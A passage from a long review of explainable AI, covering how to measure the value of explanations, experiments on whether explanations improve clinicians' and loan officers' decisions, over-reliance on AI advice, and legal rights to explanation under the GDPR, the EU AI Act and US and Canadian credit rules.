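They answer three objections to this program. One is that many existing methods are broken, so building theory on them would be a waste. They reply that foundations mean clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about current ones. Another objection is that quick experiments with new methods help practitioners sooner. They reply that solid principles save effort in the long run, which is plausible, but they give little evidence for it.

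In deep learning, engineers found what worked long before anyone could explain it. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that those engineers could see their progress in falling error rates, whereas explainability has no comparable signal. This convincingly answers the remaining objection, that theory can come later in explainability too, and it makes measurement the main obstacle. If researchers had an agreed test of whether explanations helped with a task, they might do quite well inventing methods by trial and error.

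### The value of an explanation for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves decisions. The researcher first specifies what the decision-maker doesn't know (such as whether a patient has a disease), the available actions, and how good each action is in each situation. Three values can then be estimated:

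- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker does with all the information about each case than with only the overall frequencies.
- The human-complementary value is how much of the possible improvement people's own decisions, made without the explanation, fail to capture.
- The behavioral value is how much people's decisions improve when they receive the explanation, ideally in a randomized experiment.

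Suppose a loan officer must answer yes or no in 100 cases, half of which should be yes. A model advises the officer and is right in 80 cases. An explanation flags 15 cases as doubtful, and the advice is wrong in 12 of them. If the officer follows all the advice, 80 answers are right. Overriding every flagged case corrects 12 errors and makes 3 right answers wrong, which gives 89 right answers. Overriding a random half of the flagged cases corrects 6 errors and makes 1.5 right answers wrong on average, which gives 84.5.

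Suppose also that an ideal reader of the complete files would get 92 right, that officers without the explanation always follow the advice, and that officers with it override a random half of the flagged cases:

| Value | Comparison | Gain per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | 92 with the complete files, 50 with only the overall frequencies | 42 |
| Human-complementary | 92 with the complete files, 80 from the officers' unaided decisions | 12 |
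| Behavioral | 84.5 with the explanation, 80 without it | 4.5 |

The flags could supply 9 of the 12 missing correct decisions, but the officers gain only 4.5, half of what is possible. Training the officers might therefore help more than designing a better explanation. A researcher who knew only the last figure might conclude that the explanation was weak and try to redesign it.

The same flags would help better officers much less. Officers who spotted 8 of the 12 flagged errors without the explanation, and overrode nothing else, would get 88 decisions right. Perfect use of the flags would then add only one correct decision.

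The theoretic value is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the task. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage because researchers can tell whether a task leaves room for improvement before running an experiment. They tested the measure on hospital records, using a doctor's decision about whether to order a biopsy. A correct biopsy scored 1, an unnecessary one 0, and no biopsy 0.5. Full use of the patient information raised the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could get without that information. LIME and SHAP explanations alone captured less of this gain than showing the most similar past patients did.

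### When an explanation adds nothing

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has the features and the model's prediction. The explanation is computed from them, so it adds no information about the case. In the loan example, the ideal reader of the complete files gets 92 decisions right with or without the flags. The flags help someone who sees only the advice get 9 more decisions right.

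Explanations can still be useful, because the theorem's ideal reasoner knows exactly how every combination of features relates to the outcome and can calculate with all of that knowledge effortlessly. Real loan officers use a model because they can't do that. But the theorem means that anyone who offers an explanation to someone with the complete file assumes that person has missed something, and should be able to state what it is.

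The theorem also assumes that the reasoner wants to learn about the case. An auditor may instead want to learn which model the lender uses. Two models can both give an applicant a score of 0.60 when only one would approve her after a single change. The auditor could identify the model from a counterfactual, but not from the application and score alone.

### Measuring without a ground truth

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure the quality of explanations because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Hooker and colleagues point out that if researchers knew what was important to the model, they wouldn't need to estimate it. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, that researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks have no agreed way to judge whether an account of a network's workings is complete.

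The objection is right about importance in general, as the conflicting scores for the loan applicant show, but it is weaker against narrower claims that can be checked against something definite. Researchers can build artificial problems with known answers, as Hooker and colleagues did with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. A lender can check a counterfactual by running the model on it. Maleki and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a network's behavior a proposed mechanism accounts for, much as statisticians measure how much of the variation in their data a regression explains.

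Usefulness for a stated task can be measured even when importance can't. The loan officers' figure of 84.5 correct decisions doesn't depend on any theory of what an explanation is. But measuring usefulness this way requires knowing which decisions were correct, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It also requires choosing what counts as a good result. For example, a court that wanted fewer appeals could score the Dublin explanations as a success.

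An explanation can also be useful without being true. Suppose the flags appear because the explanation attributes the output to a smudged page in the file, when the smudge has no effect on the model. If the model tends to fail on old files, which are often smudged, the officers would still get up to 89 right. Guo and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help people. Moshkovitz and colleagues think faithfulness is usually necessary, but make an exception for someone who only needs to know whether to rely on an output. That exception covers the officers but not a refused applicant, who would base her appeal on a smudge that had no effect on the decision.

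## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

To test whether explanations help loan officers, researchers have to compare three conditions: officers working alone, officers with a model's advice, and officers with the advice and an explanation. The difference between the second and third conditions is the effect of the explanation. Without the second condition, the measured effect of the explanation would also include the effect of the advice.

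In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumors on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a saliency map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the improvement, and the other 0.8 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35). The model alone was right 88.0 percent of the time, about as often as the surgeons who saw both its prediction and the map.

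### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both mistakes. For a yes/no decision, a person's accuracy depends on what they do in both kinds of case, when the advice is right and when it is wrong:

accuracy = *a* × P(follow | advice right) + (1 − *a*) × P(override | advice wrong)

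Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and a loan officer follows 70 percent of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. The officer's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent. If explanations persuade the officer to follow 80 percent of all advice, accuracy rises to 68 percent, although the officer is no better at spotting errors. The same explanations would lower accuracy if the model were usually wrong. A researcher therefore has to report results separately for cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

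Ratings of trust can't replace these measurements. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or distrust one they have to use anyway. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, measured both trust and accuracy. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with a classifier's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation named established signs of melanoma and outlined them on the image.

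Explanations raised the clinicians' trust by an average of 17.5 percent and their confidence by 12.3 percent. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2 percent without the classifier, 72.3 percent with its diagnosis and 73.2 percent with the explanation as well. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.34). The clinicians also trusted the classifier's uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones, although the display showed which were which.

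### Early experiments

People who understand a model should be better able to notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its prediction. Every version made the same predictions, so the versions differed only in what people could see of the model.

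People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, so it was more simulatable. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped. When the model made a large error on an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the weights corrected it less than people who saw a black box. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

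This is a serious problem for the claim that simple models make errors easier to catch, but it doesn't contradict the pneumonia case. There, researchers and doctors with medical knowledge were studying a model to decide whether to use it, not making decisions about a series of patients. Transparency may help people more when they evaluate a model than when they use it to make individual decisions.

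Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether people and a model could do better together than either could alone. They chose tasks on which the two were about equally accurate, because people have little to add to a much better model. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beer and books were favorable and answering questions from a law school entrance test. People who saw the model's advice did somewhat better than either alone, but adding explanations did not increase the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

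In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the breathing failure of patients described in short case histories. They tested the clinicians with a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays, called saliency maps, which gave them a chance to notice that the model was using irrelevant areas.

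Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not significant. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be systematically biased, and training might have helped them use the heatmaps.

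### Newer experiments with doctors

A later melanoma experiment was more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 percent when the dermatologists saw only the classifier's diagnosis to 82.7 percent when they also saw an explanation (*p* = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each image counted for 6.25 points, so the average gain was less than half an image per person.

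The researchers suggest several reasons why this experiment found a significant gain when the earlier one did not. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, whereas the earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust. The new classifier was more accurate (86.5 percent versus 81 percent). It also showed only its most confident explanation, while the earlier one listed every sign it had detected.

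These reasons are plausible, but the difference between the results may be due to chance. The gains were 2.8 and 0.9 points, and the published *p*-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.1 and 0.9. If the two groups of participants were separate, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Both experiments are consistent with a true gain of 1 to 2 points.

In both experiments, participants also saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed. A second look might help by itself, and neither experiment had a group that looked twice without an explanation. The researchers reply that doctors remember medical images poorly. That makes it less likely that participants remembered their earlier answers, but they could still have improved with practice.

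The newer classifier's explanations were also less closely tied to its diagnoses. The first version diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two signs, so the signs determined its answer. The second predicted the diagnosis and the signs through separate outputs, which let the researchers train it on more images. The gain in accuracy therefore came with explanations that no longer had to determine the diagnosis, which fits the view that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The two experiments can't establish this, though, because they differed in so many other ways.

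*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the insulin doses chosen by eight clinicians with those of an expert panel on 40 cases. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without the model, 1.01 when they saw its dose, and 0.89 when they saw its dose and an explanation. The further improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, and most of the overall improvement came from the less experienced clinicians.

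He and colleagues then tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. In ten cases, without telling the clinicians, they shuffled the features and their contributions so that the explanation made no medical sense. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. The clinicians must have been reading the explanations, since otherwise they would have done equally well with the shuffled ones. But He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. The score would have fallen even if the shuffled explanations had only made clinicians doubt a correct dose, so the result doesn't show how much worse the doses were.

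The way He and colleagues made the correct explanations is also a problem. They added medical rules to the explanation procedure and revised them until experts found the results sensible. The overlap between the explanations' ten main items and the factors experts considered most important rose from 58.6 to 80.6 percent. This makes the explanations easier to use when the model's logic matches doctors' reasoning, but it may hide cases where the two differ. For example, a procedure that rejected medically odd explanations could have hidden the asthma rule in the pneumonia models.

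### Formats of language-model explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model much weaker than the best ones of 2026. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

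| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Share of wrong diagnoses they adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. For the list, it shows how often radiologists adopted a wrong first suggestion.

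Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only its diagnosis, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 14.2 points. Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning, so the table gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step. That could account for several of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained after adjusting for whether the advice and explanation were correct, but it was no longer statistically significant in the cases where all three outputs were equally correct. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0 percent of the time with the reasoning and 89.6 percent with only a diagnosis. This comparison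 uses fewer cases and leaves out the ones where support made the most difference, so it can't rule out a benefit.

Doctors consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but copying this practice by giving them a ready-made list may not prevent that mistake. Radiologists who received a list of five diagnoses usually adopted the first entry when it was wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

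Most medical experiments include too few wrong predictions to reveal much about over-reliance. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, fixed the share of wrong advice at exactly 25 percent. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable and gave them advice from a language model that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications.

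| | Without explanation | With explanation | Without separate conclusions | With separate conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% | 41.9% | 35.8% |

Explanations led people to follow correct advice more often. People also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Because three quarters of the advice was right, overall accuracy rose by about 2.9 points. Showing the separate conclusions raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and made people significantly worse at overriding errors. If people had responded the same way to a model that was right only half the time, explanations would have raised accuracy by 1.2 points and the separate conclusions would have lowered it by 0.6 points.

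People treated agreement between the model's conclusions from photographs and from specifications as proof that its advice was right, although the researchers in this experiment had chosen cars for which the model was equally accurate whether or not the two agreed. In real use, agreement may well be a sign of accuracy, and it would then be sensible to consider it. Even the best-informed group was right only 66.9 percent of the time, when following every piece of advice would have made them right 75 percent of the time.

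More persuasive explanations don't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. People saw a language model's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between these versions. They followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive explanation had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

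People followed a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate themselves. An unplanned analysis suggested that this was because much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. About 30 percent of participants were more accurate than the model when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23 percent when they saw a persuasive one. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to make explanations more persuasive.

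Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 radiographers and students using a model that was right on only 12 of 21 sets of X-rays of arms and hands. Participants saw the model's heatmap first and its diagnosis afterwards. On X-rays that showed an injury or disease, their accuracy fell from 65.9 to 57.6 percent after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4 percent after the diagnosis. The heatmap alone may have confused people because it doesn't show whether the highlighted area is evidence for or against a fracture.

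By the end, participants' accuracy had risen by 13.4 points on cases where the model was right and fallen by 4.8 points where it was wrong. The fall was 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. These figures combine the effects of the heatmap and the diagnosis, so they are better evidence of over-reliance on advice than of harm from explanations.

### What the reviews find

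Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its advice did not significantly affect this difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) compared explained advice directly with unexplained advice and also found no significant benefit from explanations.

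Other reviews count results instead of pooling them:

- *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers 68 studies of saliency maps. Some found benefits, but more found no effect, and it was not unusual for people to do worse. The maps often led people to agree with wrong or uncertain predictions.
- *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.
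- Raees and Papangelis examined 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Attempts to improve it, including explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Only two of the 22 studies used experts or experienced users of AI.

Counts like these make explanations look less useful than they may be, because a small study can easily miss a small benefit. In the later melanoma experiment, 25 of the dermatologists worked in a controlled setting with a dedicated eye-tracking device. Their accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. A group of that size would have had about a one in four chance of detecting a true gain of 2.8 percentage points. A review would count this group's result as "no effect", although it was close to the result of the whole experiment.

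However, small benefits can't explain the cases where explanations made decisions worse. This evidence suggests that adding an explanation to a model's advice would improve people's average accuracy by a few points at most, and a hospital or bank would have to test its own system to find out whether the explanation helped at all.

### Why results differ

The type of explanation seems to matter. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. In several, explanations that used similar past cases or medical concepts were associated with better decisions and better opinions of the system. Attribution maps mainly improved opinions. Many such studies are small, and they use different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

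Expertise also affects how much people gain from explanations, but not in a consistent direction. In the first melanoma experiment, clinicians who were more involved in examining skin under magnification gained slightly more. The second melanoma experiment found no such relationship, and in the insulin experiment the junior clinicians gained more. Novices have more room to improve, but they are also less able to recognize a bad explanation, as the shuffled insulin explanations showed. Results from online workers judging car prices may therefore be weak evidence about doctors, and results from medical students may be weak evidence about consultants.

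The most promising account concerns the effort of checking the AI's advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking a proposed route was much easier than finding one. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review, contrasts this idea, that people weigh the effort and benefits of checking, with the finding that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is correct. Both can be true, because many explanations make advice more convincing without making it easier to check.

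Heatmaps may have mixed results for this reason. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave heatmaps to experts doing visual inspection tasks. Their preprint reports that in manufacturing, the median error rate with heatmaps was one fifth of the rate with unexplained advice. An inspector can look at the highlighted spot and see whether it has a defect. But *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) reports that when radiologists looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, a saliency map raised the share of cases they caught only from 64 to 65 percent and did not change their rate of false alarms.

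Doctors can find such a map hard to check because it shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not why. Chanda and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights the lower left of a mole. A doctor who finds a sign of melanoma there will assume that the classifier used it, but the same area may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark.

Text accompanying a model's answer can also make errors easier or harder to find. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers to difficult factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The explanations argued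 for the answer rather than describing how the model reached it, so they helped only when people could check the argument against something else. If a model's explanations became more consistent without its answers becoming more accurate, people would lose one clue that an answer was wrong.

People may not check a model's advice because checking takes time. Mishra and colleagues note that earlier researchers reduced over-reliance by making advice harder to accept immediately, but this demanded more effort from people. How much effort a loan officer needs to check the advice depends on the explanation. A SHAP value of 0.261 gives the officer nothing to look up, but an officer who learns that a late payment led the model to recommend refusal can find that payment in the bank's records.

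## Legal and moral requirements to explain

A lender may owe a refused applicant an explanation even if explanations do not make its loan officers more accurate. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, call the right to an explanation a moral right first and a legal one second. They hold that people deserve an explanation when a decision significantly affects them and they do not understand it. They cite the Dutch tax authorities, who used a black-box model to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities ordered wrongly flagged families to repay their benefits.

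The principle is appealing, but it leaves open why people deserve an explanation and what the explanation should contain. Explanations might not have exposed the Dutch model. A family told why it was flagged would not have learned how often the model flagged other families, whereas anyone with the records could have counted flags by nationality.

### Acting for oneself within institutions

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) gave a fuller argument based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People can't easily avoid the decisions of banks, employers, schools and courts, and they didn't write the rules behind them. To protect their interests, they need to understand the rules well enough to plan ahead, and to know enough about past decisions to object to mistakes and unfair treatment. Without this information, they depend on these institutions' goodwill, even when they are treated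 well. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, similarly base rights to explanation in court on the value of being able to contest decisions.

Vredenburgh's argument supports explanations that people can act on, which need not describe a model's inner workings. The refused applicant can protect her interests if she knows that clearing her debt, or disproving the late payment, would get her the loan, but a list of a million weights would not help her. The argument is weaker where a person can do nothing with an explanation. An adviser with access to the file might also sometimes protect the applicant's interests better than she could.

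Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in a 2018 article on law and machine learning, treated explanation as a way to judge whether a rule is justified. They distinguished inscrutable models, which are too complicated to follow, from nonintuitive ones, which people can follow without seeing why their rules make sense. For example, if a lender's scorecard took points off for applying after midnight, every applicant could follow the rule, but few could say whether it was fair.

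To judge such a rule, people need to know what data the lender used, what outcome it chose to predict and which alternatives it considered. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted developers to document these choices. Intuition alone is unreliable. People relying on it caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia models, but they would have approved the cancer model that withheld radiotherapy from the patients who would have benefited most.

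### Human decision-makers are opaque too

John Zerilli and three colleagues objected in 2019 that people hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold each other. Nobody can inspect the brain of a judge or a loan officer, and the reasons people give may be rationalizations that hide a bias even from themselves. When people explain a decision, we accept an account of what they believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues thought explanations of algorithms should be of the same practical kind, and that demanding more could deprive people of useful tools.

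One reply is that the human standard is too low. If judges hide their biases, perhaps courts should demand more of judges. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that algorithms need more explanation than people do.

Another reply is that opacity is easier to tolerate in humans than in models. A loan officer shares most of the applicant's common sense, and a manager can question the officer about a strange decision. A model can fail in ways no officer would, as the X-ray network did when it relied on the word "portable". A model also repeats its mistake for everyone it assesses, while a prejudiced officer affects only their own applicants. But a model is also easier to test, because an auditor can run it on 10,000 altered applications. This reply therefore supports audits at least as strongly as it supports explanations for individuals.

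Developers can examine a model in ways that nobody can examine a brain. A lender that can easily find out which facts changed a decision can't excuse itself from explaining it by pointing out that people can't do the same.

The objection succeeds against a general duty to show every applicant how a model works inside, but not against a duty to give reasons, which people already expect from judges and officials. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that UNESCO's recommendation on AI similarly connects explanations with the right to a fair trial, because people can hardly challenge an outcome they don't understand. The recommendation isn't binding, so applicants can insist on an explanation only if a law entitles them to one.

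### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) finds five purposes for legal duties to explain in EU and French law: letting people contest decisions, correcting unequal access to information, controlling a system's performance, evaluating individual results, and making public administration open.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mainly serves the first of these purposes. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information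 about the logic involved".

Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of its introductory text. Two judgments about credit scores have settled much of the dispute.

In the first case, a lender refused a loan to a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. On that view, nobody had to explain the score, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

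The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The ruling may not apply where a lender's officers often depart from the score, since the score may not then play the determining role that the CJEU described.

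The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

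The court held that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated procedure worked and why it gave its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, and the complexity of the calculations doesn't excuse a company from providing it. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it reached the rating that lost the customer her contract, if that rating differed from the one it had described to her.

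The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For the refused loan applicant, this could mean telling her that she would have got the loan without the late payment or without the high debt.

Such a statement fits the court's wording better than the purpose it gives for the right. According to the judgment, the right is mainly meant to let people contest decisions, but a counterfactual usually can't show that a refusal was wrong. The applicant's separate right to see the data the lender holds about her helps her more, because she could find a wrongly recorded late payment there. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU legislation already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision.

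The court ruled that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The judgment rules out Austria's law, which generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The applicant may still have to rely on an official to check that her explanation is true. The expert in the Austrian case had wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check for herself, but such a list could expose other people's data.

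### Newer EU rules on credit and AI

Since 20 November 2026, the national laws that implement the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive have applied to new consumer loans. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer make the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her view and ask for a review.

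Górski welcomes the lower threshold but finds the content of the duty vague. An explanation of the "logic" could range from a statement that the lender used AI to a set of formulas. The GDPR uses similar language, so courts may well interpret the directive in light of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that the organizations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that relies on a high-risk system listed in Annex III if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

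In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's high-risk rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline for Annex III systems back by 16 months. Article 13 therefore applies to them from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 86 may still apply from its original date of 2 August 2026, because it belongs to the chapter on monitoring and market surveillance, in a section on remedies, rather than to the postponed chapter on high-risk systems. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in the postponed chapter, so a person who relied on it before December 2027 could expect a dispute about whether it applied yet.

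The delay did not change the duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendments mostly cosmetic.

The refused loan applicant may never need Article 86. Under its third paragraph, it applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. That is probably correct for ordinary consumer loans, but Article 86 could still matter for credit outside the directive. It could also matter for someone whose hiring, schooling or benefits depended on a listed system, if an official made the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply.

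### Credit, medicine and banking in North America

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The duty is meant to discourage discrimination and help people find mistakes in their records. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that guidance.

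The reasons a lender gives an applicant can be very short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons from a credit score, such as comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with all applicants or with those who only just qualified.

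This choice can change the main reason given, much as the comparison population changes SHAP values. On the points scorecard for the loan example, high debt adds 2 points of risk and a late payment adds 1. If 10 percent of all applicants have high debt and 50 percent have a late payment, the average applicant has 0.2 points for debt and 0.5 for late payments. The refused applicant exceeds these averages by 1.8 and 0.5, so debt is the main reason for her refusal. But if the approved applicants closest to the cutoff all have high debt and no late payment, then compared with them, the only reason is her late payment. Both reasons are true and both methods are acceptable, but an applicant who hears only about the late payment won't learn that clearing her debt would also get her the loan.

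In the United States, developers of medical software can sometimes avoid regulation by making the software's recommendations explainable. Under a 2016 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not treat some decision-support software as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images isn't eligible for the exemption. Developers can still sell software that isn't exempt, but they have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

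The test assumes that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is wrong. Experiments give only weak support for this. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm done by a biased model.

In Canada, the federal supervisor of banks and insurers published its final model-risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI along with older statistical models. Institutions must assess how risky each model is and match their review and monitoring to that risk. The risks they must manage include difficulty in explaining a model. The guideline protects the institution's soundness and creates no rights for customers whose applications are refused.

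The rules differ in who receives the account and in what it describes:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Recipient | Main goal | Subject of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | In force | Affected person | Contestation | The decision: how the procedure used her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Applies since 20 November 2026 | Loan applicant | Contestation and review | The decision: the assessment and its effect |
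| AI Act, Article 13 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Organization using the system | Correct use and oversight | The model |
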